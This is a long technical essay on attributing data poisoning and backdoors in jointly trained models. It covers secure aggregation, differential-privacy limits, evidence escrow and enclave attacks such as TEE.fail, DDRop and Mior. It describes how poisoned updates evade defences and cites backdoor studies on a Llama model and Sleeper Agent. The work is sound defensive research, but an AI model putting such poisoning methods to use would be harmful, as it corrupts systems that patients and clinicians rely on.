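If different clients take part in each round, the server can learn something about individual clients by comparing rounds. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, a 2025 design compatible with secure aggregation, clients report how well the latest combined model performs on their own data, and the server adjusts the reputations of those who took part in the previous round. This wouldn't help much with ten hospitals that all take part in every round, since they would share the credit and blame equally. It would also miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

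If a hospital loses its connection partway through a round, its partners' masks fail to cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having each client split the secrets behind its masks among the others, so that a group of more than half of them can rebuild the masks. Each client also adds a second, private mask. For any one client, honest partners will help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

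If the server kept what hospital four sent and the hospitals kept their pieces of the secrets, any six of the ten hospitals could break the rule together and uncover hospital four's update. Once the hospitals delete their pieces, the server's records can't identify anyone, and the hospitals would have to rely on retraining instead.

The server can still be the culprit under secure aggregation. *When the Aggregator Cheats* tested its attack with a server that saw only summed updates, and the server could extract enough from the sums to plant a backdoor. The paper adds that stronger protocols can verify the aggregation, but running them on models with billions of parameters remains resource-intensive. An investigator may therefore have to suspect the server as well as the clients, without individual updates that could clear any client.

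### Getting some of the evidence back

A project can ask each client to prove something about its update without revealing it. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that an update is no larger than an agreed limit. Earlier systems that kept working despite cheating clients either made each client's work grow with the square of the number of clients, or needed 9 to 13 exchanges with the server to add up the updates of 1,000 clients. Armadillo needs three exchanges, and its clients do about 1.6 times as much computation as clients in the best earlier system.

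The server knows whose proof failed, so it can identify a client that sends an enormous update. But a poisoned update of ordinary size passes. Ma and colleagues promise only that malicious clients can't distort the sum except by misreporting within the allowed range. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that optimise poisoned updates to get past common defences, some by keeping the changes small.

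Another remedy is to add up the updates in small, overlapping groups. Suppose nine hospitals are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and the server learns the sum for each row and each column. If only the second row and the third column look poisoned, the culprit is the hospital where they cross. Any combination of the six sums still mixes updates from at least three hospitals. With two culprits, the answer may be ambiguous. If rows one and two and columns one and two all look poisoned, the culprits could be at either pair of opposite corners of that square, or there could be more than two.

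*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) tested a larger version with 15 clients in eight groups of four. The server judged each group's combined model on 100 labelled images and then worked out which clients best explained the results. This took a single round, with about twice the usual communication. Each client got the privacy of a sum over four clients instead of 15.

In a test of FedGT on CIFAR-10 photos, five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer. Without any defence, the model mistook 38% of horses for deer. The better of FedGT's two versions cut this to 5%, close to the 4% the server would have achieved if it had known the attackers in advance. Overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 80.5% if the server had known the attackers, partly because FedGT also excluded honest clients.

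Honest clients fared worse on skin images divided by the equipment that took them. About 20% of the group tests gave the wrong result, and the method flagged honest clients whose data were merely unusual. Removing these clients sometimes improved the model.

The group tests also depend on the server knowing what damage to look for. Testing on a hundred ordinary images wouldn't expose a backdoor with a secret trigger. After an incident, the server could apply the FLForensics formula to each group's stored sum. This should show which groups pushed the model towards the error, but Xhemrishi and colleagues didn't try it.

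A project can also keep encrypted evidence that someone can open only under agreed conditions. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) applies this idea to clients' identities, since it hides even which registered clients took part. Every submission carries an encrypted tag. If a client submits twice in one round or exceeds the size limit, a committee can open the tag and see whether the same unknown client has offended before. A separate committee can find out the client's name only after a set number of linked offences, because an honest client may exceed the limit by accident.

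In the prototype, a client needs about two milliseconds to create a submission, and each of the two openings takes less than five. But the system never opens the tag of an accepted submission, and a backdoor that a radiologist notices months later would normally have arrived in accepted submissions. Mishra and colleagues also place harmful updates within the size limit outside the system's scope.

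The ten hospitals could set a broader rule that allows them to uncover an update only after a confirmed incident. The server would store every masked update, and the hospitals would keep their pieces of the secrets. The masked updates would take about as much storage as the ordinary ones that FLForensics keeps. The hospitals' privacy would then depend on no six of them conspiring at any time while they kept the pieces, rather than only during one round.

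### What differential privacy limits

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the finished model may still reveal something about one contributor's data. Differential privacy limits this, usually through DP-SGD, a training method that shrinks any record's gradient that exceeds a set length, sums the gradients and adds random noise to the total.

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one contributor's data. Training M satisfies contributor-level differential privacy if, for every set O of possible models,

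Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means that the contributor's data barely change the odds of any result. The number δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The record-level version, which Fu and colleagues use, compares datasets that differ in a single record.

This inequality limits every possible test of guilt that uses only the released model. Let D contain hospital four's poisoned scans, let D′ contain honest scans from hospital four instead, and leave the other nine hospitals' data unchanged. An investigator's test, however clever, amounts to a list of models that would lead to an accusation. Call that list O. The left side of the inequality is then the true positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate:

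true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Suppose the hospitals tolerate a false positive rate of 0.1%. With ε = 1, the true positive rate can't exceed 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, plus δ. Such a test would miss a guilty hospital more than 99.7% of the time.

| ε | e^ε | Upper limit, starting from 0.1% (plus δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
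| 8 | 2,981 | None |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit. Applying the inequality to the chance of not accusing the hospital gives a slightly tighter limit, but even that permits a true positive rate of 99.97%. The guarantee therefore no longer rules out a test that good, though such a test may not exist.

An investigator who already knows that exactly one of the ten hospitals is guilty has a somewhat easier task. If hospital four is guilty rather than hospital eight, the training dataset differs in both hospitals' data, so the resulting model can be up to e^(2ε) times as likely in one case as in the other. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, that is about 7.4 times. If all ten hospitals were equally suspect beforehand, examining the model could raise the probability of hospital four's guilt from 10% to at most 7.4 / (7.4 + 9), or 45%.

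### The same limit restrains the poisoner

Now let O be the list of models that read a marked, abnormal scan as healthy. Suppose training with honest data from hospital four would produce such a model once in 1,000 runs. If ε = 1, the inequality implies that hospital four can't raise that chance above 0.27% plus δ. The limits in the last column of the table therefore apply to both the investigator and the attacker.

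A contributor-level privacy guarantee strong enough to hide a lone culprit also makes a lone culprit very unlikely to succeed. If the backdoor appears anyway, the investigator should look harder at an accident, a group of culprits or a mistake in the privacy software. The guarantee limits a lone culprit much less when the error is already common. If honest training would lead to a misread scan 20% of the time, one hospital could raise that to 54%.

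Ten hospitals training a classifier together would struggle to get client-level differential privacy at ε = 1. The noise has to hide one hospital's entire contribution, about a tenth of everything the model learns from, so the classifier would probably be poor. With a million phones, the same noise would hardly matter.

### Protection for one scan is not protection for a hundred

Many projects promise differential privacy only for single records. A contributor can poison more than one, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the number grows. To get from an honest dataset to one with k poisoned records, change the records one at a time. Each step can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so with δ = 0 the combined limit is

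Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) is in O]

Record-level privacy protects a group of scans less as the group grows, a property called group privacy. With ε = 1 and a starting chance of 0.1%, five poisoned scans raise the limit on the chance of identifying the culprit to about 15%, and seven remove the limit. The project would need ε = 0.0002 per scan to hide all of a hospital's 5,000 scans as well as ε = 1 hides one. A hospital that poisons hundreds of scans therefore can't count on record-level privacy to conceal it.

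In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to judge film reviews, and planted a backdoor in varying numbers of the 67,349 training examples. The privacy guarantee covered single records.

| Poisoned examples | Backdoor success without privacy | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 99% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
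| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Private training stopped the backdoor with 67 examples but had no effect with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues say that this follows the theory. The general pattern does, but the theory didn't guarantee the 2% result, because with 67 records and ε = 1 the formula allows an increase by a factor of e^67. DP-SGD often protects better than its guarantee because shrinking each gradient and adding noise limits the effect a few unusual examples can have. When thousands of examples push in the same direction, their combined effect survives the noise.

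Privacy reduced accuracy on clean reviews from about 96% to 94% with ε = 8, and to between 88% and 90% with ε = 1. The tighter setting gave little extra protection here, so I expect most projects to choose a value near ε = 8, where the formal limits on both the attacker and the investigator are close to useless.

Other studies disagree about whether privacy helps against poisoning. Waheed and colleagues cite one that found private models more vulnerable than undefended ones in some settings, and another that attributes the protection to shrinking gradients alone, at values of ε too large to guarantee anything. Both studies used small or simple models. More theoretical studies use the differential privacy inequality to prove how many training records an attacker could change without altering a prediction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential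 Privacy* (2026) reports stronger guarantees of this kind for DP-SGD than earlier analysis did, on small image datasets.

### Records outside the guarantee

The limits above apply to someone who has only the released model. They don't apply to the scans, gradients and logs inside the enclave, which may differ greatly between a guilty hospital and an innocent one. If someone kept these records, a tracing program that reads them can identify the culprit even when the released model doesn't contain enough evidence to do so.

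Private training changes which training examples an attribution method identifies as influential. Fu and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and again without the noise, then used TracIn to list the 100 most influential training photos for each test photo in a sample. The two lists shared 52% of their photos at ε = 68, 46% at ε = 7 and 47% at ε = 4. Since ε = 68 guarantees practically no privacy, and the overlap changed little at the stricter settings, part of the disagreement may come from ordinary differences between training runs. The researchers don't report the overlap between two runs without noise.

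Fu and colleagues also mislabelled 10% of the training photos and searched for them using the same scores. Private training made the search only slightly less reliable. This is encouraging for tracing because poisoned records with wrong labels are more like mislabelled photos than like the typical influential photo. But they didn't test a backdoor, and a well-hidden trigger might be harder to find.

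Restoring traceability this way limits the privacy a project can guarantee. DP-SGD's standard guarantee covers the saved checkpoints as well as the finished model, so calculating a TracIn score for one record reveals nothing further about the others. Some newer proofs give a better guarantee for the same noise if the intermediate models stay secret, but Fu and colleagues point out that a project that uses checkpoints for attribution can't rely on those proofs. DP-SGD's guarantee doesn't cover publishing the scores of all the training records, because calculating them means reading the private records again.

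If announcing the culprit's name also had to satisfy contributor-level privacy with ε = 1, the 0.27% limit would apply to the tracing program too, however many records it could read. The hospitals can't promise both that no single hospital's data will noticeably affect what they publish and that they will name the hospital that poisoned the model.

A tracing program can still protect individual patients. Suppose it counts how many of each hospital's scans closely match the incident and adds random noise to each count before comparing them. Changing one patient's scan changes one count by at most one. With Laplace noise, a standard choice, guaranteeing ε = 1 per patient requires noise with an average size of one, and the noise would exceed ten in size only about once in 22,000 draws. If hospital four has 100 matching scans and the others have almost none, the program would name hospital four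 nearly every time.

Each investigation adds to the patients' privacy loss. If the hospitals trained the classifier with ε = 1 per scan and investigating an incident this way added another 1, the total would be ε = 2 after one incident and 11 after ten. The hospitals would have to decide before training how much of the total privacy loss they allow should be reserved for investigations.

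## Keeping evidence sealed until an arbiter needs it

A tracing program can only use evidence that someone has kept. Clinics may not notice the marked scans until two years after training, by which time hospital four has replaced its servers and hospital nine has left the project. The hospitals therefore need to preserve evidence in a form that nobody can read until an incident occurs. They also need an arbiter they trust to examine it then and decide who is responsible.

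### Logs, commitments and escrow

A log is a list of events, such as "hospital four uploaded 5,000 scans on 3 March". Whoever controls the file can edit it. A sealed log makes edits detectable, usually by chaining the entries together with a hash function H, which produces short codes like the one CalTrain stores for each example:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

Altering entry 3 changes h₃ and every code after it, so anyone who kept the latest code can detect the edit.

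A commitment fixes a dataset without revealing it. The hospital picks a random number r, publishes c = H(r, data), and keeps r and the data to itself. If it later reveals both, anyone can recompute c. The hospital can't find other data that give the same c, and outsiders can't learn anything useful from c alone. The random number protects privacy by preventing outsiders from testing guesses about the data. If CalTrain's hashes don't include one, an insurer with a stolen copy of CalTrain's database could hash a patient's scan and look for a match.

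An escrowed dataset is an encrypted copy that someone other than its owner stores. An escrowed key decrypts such a copy. One third party may hold the whole key, or several people may each hold a piece.

| Evidence | What it can show later | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Log | What someone recorded at the time | Show that nobody edited it, or recover any data |
| Sealed log | That nobody changed the entries after a known date | Show that the entries were true or complete, or recover any data |
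| Commitment | That data produced now are the data fixed then | Recover data that nobody produces |
| Escrowed dataset | What the stored records contain | Show that the model trained on them, unless a commitment links the two |
| Escrowed key | Nothing by itself | Recover anything once the encrypted copy has gone |

### The hospital that lost its files

In Cerebro, a system for joint training under secure multi-party computation (MPC), each contributor publishes a signed commitment to its data before training, and the computation stops if anyone's input doesn't match. If the model later misbehaves, an outside auditor runs a secure computation with each contributor in turn. The contributor enters its data again, and the computation checks them against the commitment, so a contributor that swaps its poisoned scans for clean ones fails the check. The computation then runs an audit program that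 the contributors have agreed on, without revealing the data to the auditor.

But suppose hospital four says a flood destroyed its servers. Its commitment shows that it once had a particular dataset, but the dataset can't be recovered from the commitment. Cerebro's rule treats any contributor that is offline or makes the audit fail as malicious, so an honest hospital would be blamed after a real flood. Excusing anyone who reports a loss would let a culprit escape blame by lying.

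Claiming a loss is some evidence of guilt, but not enough to prove it. Suppose hospital four had a 10% chance of being guilty before the claim, a guilty hospital always claims a loss, and 5% of honest hospitals really suffer one. The claim then raises the probability of guilt to 69%, or 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05).

CalTrain has the same weakness. If photos disappeared independently at the 26% rate Gu and colleagues found for the Buckley links, an honest contributor could produce all nine photos from one lookup only about 7% of the time (0.74⁹).

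### Binding the data, the model and the prediction

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, point out that Cerebro audits each contributor's data separately, which rules out tests that need everyone's data, such as retraining without one hospital. Their own system, Arc, ties the whole process together with receipts. (Lycklama had also worked on Camel, which supplies one of Arc's audit methods.)

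1. Each hospital commits to its data, and the MPC servers check their secret pieces against the commitment before training.
2. The servers also commit to the finished model and to the random numbers used in training, then jointly sign the full list. Each hospital checks that its own commitment is there and adds its signature.
3. When a clinic receives a prediction, the servers extend the receipt to cover the clinic's scan and the model's answer.
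4. If the clinic requests an audit, it submits the receipt and the scan. The hospitals and the model's owner enter their data and model again, the servers check everything against the receipt, and an approved audit program runs.

A clinic can't frame a hospital by inventing a prediction it never received, nor can it run its own program to copy out patients' records. Arc's audits also use a form of MPC that identifies anyone who makes the computation fail. Ordinary MPC protocols often can't do this, so a culprit could crash every audit anonymously.

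Checking data against a commitment is slow under MPC, and Arc's main technical advance is a cheaper way of doing it. The hospital treats its data x₁, …, x_d as the coefficients of a polynomial and commits to that:

g(b) = x₁b + x₂b² + … + x_d bᵈ

The servers pick a random point b and calculate g(b) from their secret pieces, which takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers. The hospital then proves that the polynomial it committed to has the same value at b. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than d points. For 5,000 small photos, d is about 15 million, while the servers choose among more than 10⁷⁵ points, so a hospital that changed one pixel would almost certainly fail the check. A random mask stops g(b) from leaking information about the data.

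One pass over the CIFAR-10 photos took 15 hours under MPC, with servers that followed the protocol on a fast local network. Arc's checks added about four minutes, while checks based on ordinary hashes added 9.8 hours and checks based on the kind of commitment Cerebro uses added eight days. A receipt for one prediction is 720 bytes.

Arc still requires the hospitals to produce their data again. If hospital four can't, Arc correctly identifies it as the one that stopped the audit, but nobody learns whether the flood was real. The servers could avoid this by keeping their secret pieces of the data after training. Lycklama and colleagues decided against doing so because people would have to maintain the pieces for years, refresh them periodically and pass them on to new servers.

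*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which removes the auditor. It is designed for a company that trains a model on its own data. The company publishes commitments to the data and the model, along with a zero-knowledge proof that training on the committed data produced the model. Anyone can later ask the company to run an audit program, and it returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly on the same data and model.

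Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the lowest cost of an audit at $10 for a small recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. Checking a proof takes about ten milliseconds, but proving a single training step on one image took between 47 and 328 seconds for one network, depending on numerical precision. At the faster rate, proving 30 passes over 50,000 photos would take more than two years on one machine. The team also states that ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data. A company that trained on poisoned data could still produce a valid proof of that training.

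| System | What it fixes during training | What an investigation needs | If a contributor's data are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalTrain | A hash of every example | The contributor's original examples | The search still names the contributor, but nobody can inspect the example |
| Cerebro | A commitment to each dataset | Each contributor online, with its data | The contributor counts as malicious |
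| Arc | Commitments to the data, model, randomness and predictions | All the data and the model again | The audit stops and names the contributor |
| ZkAudit | Commitments and a proof of training | The trainer, with all the data | The trainer can't answer |

### An escrow for the ten hospitals

None of these systems keeps a copy of the training data that an arbiter could open without the suspect's help. The hospitals could add such a copy to their enclave project as follows.

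1. Before anyone uploads a scan, the hospitals approve the training program, the tracing program and the rules for opening the evidence. Attestation covers both programs.
2. Each hospital signs a commitment to every scan it uploads. The enclave checks the scan against the commitment and returns a signed receipt.
3. The enclave saves the scans, the starting values of the model, the order in which training used the records, and 50 checkpoints. It encrypts all this under a key K that it generates itself, and sends copies to two storage companies. It also keeps a sealed log of uploads and programs, and sends the latest hash to all ten hospitals every hour.
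4. The enclave splits K into two halves, A and B, which are useless apart. It divides A among the ten hospitals so that any five can rebuild it, and B among three outside custodians, such as a notary, a medical regulator and a university, so that any two can. Then it erases K.
5. To open the evidence, an independent radiologist must confirm several misread scans with something in common. The arbiter then signs an order listing them, which goes into the log. The key holders send their pieces straight to an attested enclave running the tracing program, and never to the arbiter.
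6. The arbiter may run only the approved tests, such as responsibility scores, unlearning and retraining without the suspects. The arbiter sees the results, and up to 20 scans from any hospital above the threshold, without patients' names. The accused hospital sees everything that concerns it.
7. The arbiter tells the other hospitals which hospital the evidence points to, if any, which incidents the test used and the fingerprint of the program that ran. The scores and the scans stay private.
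8. On a date set in the agreement, the key holders destroy their pieces and the storage companies delete the encrypted files, unless an investigation is under way.

To divide A, the enclave can choose a random polynomial with A as its constant term, f(x) = A + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴, and give hospital i the value f(i). Any five values determine the polynomial and so reveal A, but four values are equally consistent with every possible A.

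A threshold of five is a compromise between keeping A secret and being able to recover it. If up to four hospitals may be malicious, the threshold must be at least five, or they could rebuild A by themselves, and at most six, or they could block every investigation by refusing to help. If all four refuse and each honest hospital has a 5% chance of losing its piece, the investigation fails 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶) with a threshold of six, because all six honest hospitals must still have their pieces. With a threshold of five, one of them can lose its piece, and the failure rate falls to about 3%. For the custodians, who need two of three pieces, it is about 0.7%.

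In the marked-scan example, three clinics report errors, a radiologist confirms them, and five hospitals and two custodians release their pieces. The tracing program ranks hospital four first, and retraining without its scans removes the error. The flood at hospital four no longer matters because the arbiter has the scans the hospital submitted and its signature on the commitments.

The flood still matters for establishing intent, because the hospital's original scanner files were never in escrow. The hospitals could escrow the originals too, with a greater loss of privacy, but a saboteur who planned ahead would alter them first. An investigator would then need backups or the scanner's own memory.

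### Ways to break the seal

A server operator can replace the log with last month's copy, and checking the hashes won't reveal this because every hash in the old copy is correct. The enclave therefore sends the latest hash to the hospitals. If a hospital holds a newer hash than the log contains, someone has rolled the log back. The hospitals' hashes would also expose an operator who rewrote the log from an early entry onwards, provided at least one hospital kept its hashes and reports the mismatch.

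An operator can also stop an event from ever reaching the log. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's enclave technology for cloud servers does not guarantee availability, so whoever runs the server can starve the enclave of resources or shut it down. A hospital that uploads a scan and gets no receipt knows at once that something went wrong. If the log also gets a numbered entry every hour, the hospitals can see that an hour is missing, but not what should have been recorded.

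Five colluding hospitals could rebuild A, but they would also need two custodians to get K. A leaking arbiter is harder to guard against, because no technique can stop someone from revealing what they remember, but limiting the arbiter to 20 scans keeps the damage small. An arbiter colluding with a culprit could do more harm by refusing to open the evidence, so the agreement should let the hospitals appeal to a second arbiter.

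### Attacks on the enclave itself

The enclave signs the receipts, holds K briefly and runs the tracing program, so a hardware weakness affects nearly every step. Researchers reported several such weaknesses in 2025 and 2026.

Researchers used TEE.fail, an attack that needs equipment costing under $1,000, to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's current enclaves (The Hacker News, 2025). In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations on fully updated machines. With the extracted keys, they could also run AI workloads outside the protection of Nvidia's graphics-chip enclave. The attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

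The chip makers leave it to others to prevent such attacks. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design assumes that the company running the server's software can't be trusted, but that whoever houses the machine won't physically tamper with it. In today's clouds, one company usually does both.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needed only a brief visit to the server and about $159 worth of parts. Memory encryption on these chips does not verify that data are current, and the team made a processor accept old data as new. On Intel's enclave, they could also forge an attestation, so that a machine running a backdoored program appeared to be running the approved one. A tracing service that counts its queries in enclave memory might therefore be vulnerable to having that count rolled back, even without a restart.

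Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation from AMD's first generation of these processors. In November 2026, researchers published two more attacks on AMD, Mior and Skyfall. Both require control of the hypervisor, the software that runs a cloud server's virtual machines.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior let researchers read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, and forge attestation reports. They tested it on one processor, and it requires control of the server's start-up firmware. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own account, describes it as software-only. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, which is worrying for an escrow that depends on a key nobody may see.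 AMD planned to send server makers firmware updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so a hospital would have to ask its cloud provider whether it had installed them.

A flaw in the connection can also mislead a hospital that checks a genuine enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a client verified a genuine enclave but sent its data to a different machine. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp. In the hospitals' escrow, the key holders could send their pieces to an impostor in the same way.

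These attacks threaten patients' privacy more directly than they threaten the evidence. A thief who reads the scans can't invalidate the hospitals' signatures, because those don't depend on the enclave. Someone with a stolen attestation key could forge a log and backdate it two years, but its hashes wouldn't match those the hospitals received at the time. The arbiter can also repeat the traceback on another manufacturer's hardware, so a forger would have to break both manufacturers' hardware.

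It also matters who could carry out the attack. A clerk who poisons hospital four's scans has no access to the cloud company's servers. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists weaknesses of Intel's and AMD's enclaves, but argues that these weaknesses shouldn't stop universities from using enclaves to guard against research fraud. That seems right for the hospitals too, unless the cloud company is a suspect, in which case attestation alone is weak evidence in its favour.

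### How long to keep it

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it and lets people ask for their data to be erased. It makes an exception for data needed to establish or defend a legal claim. That exception applies much more clearly to a dispute that has begun than to one that may never happen, so the hospitals can't assume it covers years of routine escrow.

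The escrow can be designed to allow deletion. The enclave encrypts each scan under its own key and keeps the list of these keys encrypted under K. When patients ask for erasure, the enclave removes their keys from the list, encrypts the new list under a new K and issues pieces of the new K, and the holders destroy their old pieces. Doing this once a month would handle each month's requests together. If the hospital also destroys the random number behind a scan's commitment, nobody can test whether the commitment matches a particular patient.

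But nobody can prove that a key holder destroyed a piece without copying it first. A culprit could also abuse the right to erasure by claiming that the patients behind its 100 marked scans had all asked to withdraw. The agreement could freeze deletions of disputed scans once an arbiter opens an investigation. It could also require a log of the number and date of earlier deletions, so that the arbiter can look more closely at a pattern such as a hundred requests from one hospital in the week after the first report.

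Keeping less than the full data also protects patients. The table compares the options for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos. The gradients and sketches cover UTrace's 50 checkpoints, and a sketch is a gradient UTrace has shrunk to 64 numbers.

| What the project keeps | Size | Risk to privacy | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and labels | 0.15 GB | Highest, since whoever opens the file sees every record | Run any test, including retraining and methods invented later |
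| Full gradients | 112 TB | High, since attackers can sometimes rebuild records from gradients | Score contributors for any incident |
| Last-layer gradients | 51 GB | Probably lower, but these are still numbers derived from each record | Score contributors, missing effects in earlier layers |
| Sketches | 0.64 GB | Lower again, with no formal guarantee | Score contributors approximately |
| Commitments | 0.002 GB | Very low while the random numbers stay secret | Check records that someone else produces |

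Chest scans are larger than these photos, but at 10 megabytes each, 50,000 would fill only about 500 gigabytes. Privacy is therefore a much better reason than storage to discard the scans.

An investigator with only sketches can't retrain the classifier without hospital four's scans or look at the marked ones, so an accusation would rest on similarity scores. I would keep the full scans for the first year or so, when a newly released classifier is likely to get the most scrutiny, then the sketches for a few more years, and finally only the commitments and the log. The right dates depend on how long clinics use the classifier.

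### What commercial services promise

Companies already sell services, often called data clean rooms, that let organisations analyse their combined data without showing it to one another. Microsoft says its Azure Confidential Clean Rooms check that collaborators have approved a query and consented to the use of their data, and keep tamper-resistant audit trails. The service, which Microsoft lists as a preview, also lets collaborators draw up tamper-resistant contracts.

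Microsoft's Azure confidential ledger stores records that users can add to but not change. Microsoft suggests sharing selected records with auditors and offers a receipt for each transaction so that customers can check for tampering. The Swiss company Decentriq promises an audit log that only the partners can see and that Decentriq can't alter. Its more advanced clean room requires data owners to approve each computation before outsiders can see the results.

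According to Microsoft's *What is Azure Databricks Clean Rooms?*, the service records detailed information about collaborators' actions in an events table and an audit log. A hospital considering it should ask who can change those records.

These descriptions come from the vendors, who promise a record of actions. Such a record could show that hospital four uploaded 5,000 scans on 3 March and that nobody has altered the entry since, but not whether 100 of the scans had a mark in the corner. The hospitals could use one of these ledgers for their hourly hashes and the arbiter's orders, but they would probably have to build the escrow and the tracing program themselves.

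## What would count as proof in a dispute

Suppose the arbiter opens the hospitals' escrow and the tracing program ranks hospital four first, but hospital four denies having done anything. The dispute will then involve four things that people easily confuse.

- A score measures how closely a hospital's scans match the incident. A score of 0.40 doesn't mean a 40% chance of anything.
- An error rate describes how the method did in tests where the researchers knew the answer.
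- The probability of guilt concerns hospital four. It depends on the error rates and on how likely guilt was before anyone ran the program.
- Proof is whatever a court or a contract accepts as enough. Civil courts in the US and England usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

For the arithmetic, a guilty hospital is one whose data contain the poison, whoever put it there.

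### From an error rate to a probability of guilt

Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(guilty, given an accusation) = (prior × true positive rate) / (prior × true positive rate + (1 − prior) × false positive rate)

The prior is the probability of guilt before the test. A prior of 1% would be about right if one project in ten had a single poisoner among its ten members. At that prior, 1,000 of 100,000 hospitals would be guilty. A method with a true positive rate of 99.8% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 998 of the guilty hospitals and 99 of the 99,000 innocent ones. So 998 of the 1,097 flagged hospitals, or about 91%, would be guilty.

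In this example, an accused hospital has a 9% chance of being innocent, even though the false positive rate is 0.1%. Someone who treats the false positive rate as the chance of innocence would conclude that the hospital is 99.9% certain to be guilty, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

The table applies the rule to the CIFAR-10 tests by Rose and colleagues with one culprit in ten. The last column uses a prior of 10%, which suits an investigator who already knows that exactly one of the ten hospitals is guilty.

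| Method and attack | True positives | False positives | Guilt, from a 1% prior | Guilt, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTrace on BadNets, at the intended false positive rate | 99.8% | 0.1% | 91% | 99% |
| UTrace on BadNets, as measured | 99.8% | 0.02% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Unlearning on BadNets, as measured | 100% | 2.47% | 29% | 82% |
| UTrace on Sleeper Agent, as measured | 35.3% | 0.10% | 78% | 98% |

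Unlearning caught every culprit in its test, but if only 1% of hospitals were guilty, an accusation based on it would probably be wrong. Among 100,000 hospitals, it would flag all 1,000 guilty ones and about 2,445 innocent ones, so a flagged hospital would have a 29% chance of being guilty. An arbiter who relied on the intended false-positive rate of 0.1% would have calculated 91%.

A test can also fail to clear a contributor it doesn't flag. If the attack was like Sleeper Agent and UTrace doesn't flag hospital four, the probability that the hospital is guilty falls only from 1% to 0.65%.

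### How false accusations accumulate

A single investigation tests ten hospitals, and a widely used classifier may lead to many investigations. Suppose exactly one of the ten hospitals is guilty and errors are independent.

| Incidents traced | Chance of at least one false accusation, at 0.1% | Expected number | Chance of at least one false accusation, at 2.47% | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
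| 1 | 0.9% | 0.009 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 0.09 | 89% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 59% | 0.9 | Over 99.9% | 22 |

The hospitals could set a stricter threshold. Keeping the chance of any false accusation over 100 incidents to 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.001%. To be reasonably sure they had reached that rate, they would need about 270,000 scores from innocent hospitals with no false alarms.

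Errors are unlikely to be independent. If hospital nine's patients resemble those at the clinics that report incidents, the method may accuse it repeatedly, and ten accusations will look like ten pieces of evidence when they have a single cause. If treated as independent, two accusations by a method with the rates in the first row would raise the probability of guilt to 99.99%, but if both scans carry the same mark, the second adds almost nothing. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed a robbery conviction after a prosecutor multiplied invented probabilities for features such as a moustache and a yellow car, as if they were independent. The hospitals should count a hundred misread scans with the same corner mark as one incident.

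### What the published rates take for granted

The rates apply to hospital four only if its case shares three conditions with the tests, and a real consortium might not meet any of them.

For a tracing method's test results to count as proof, the disputed attack must be like those in the tests. The BadNets attack in the tests poisoned 5% of the photos, but Rose and colleagues themselves note that stealthy attacks can work with control of less than 1% of the training set. On two attacks that poisoned 1%, UTrace's true positive rate was 50% or lower, and its rate on unpublished attacks is unknown.

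Contributors must have similar data. Rose and colleagues drew each contributor's mix of classes from a distribution with little variation, so a class that made up 10% of the whole dataset would typically make up 7% to 13% of one contributor's photos. Real hospitals differ far more. A cancer centre and a clinic for routine check-ups might have almost opposite mixes. The false positive rate for the hospital with the most unusual patients could be many times the average.

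The third condition is that the incidents used to set the threshold behave like the incident under investigation. Unlearning's result was only 2.47% because its threshold was set on a clean model's ordinary mistakes and didn't suit a backdoored model.

A published false positive rate of 0% also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The Witches' Brew results are consistent with as few as 24 attacks, which would give 216 chances to accuse an innocent contributor. A method with a true false positive rate of 1.4% would make no false accusations in 216 chances about 5% of the time.

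### Gatecrashers and blue buses

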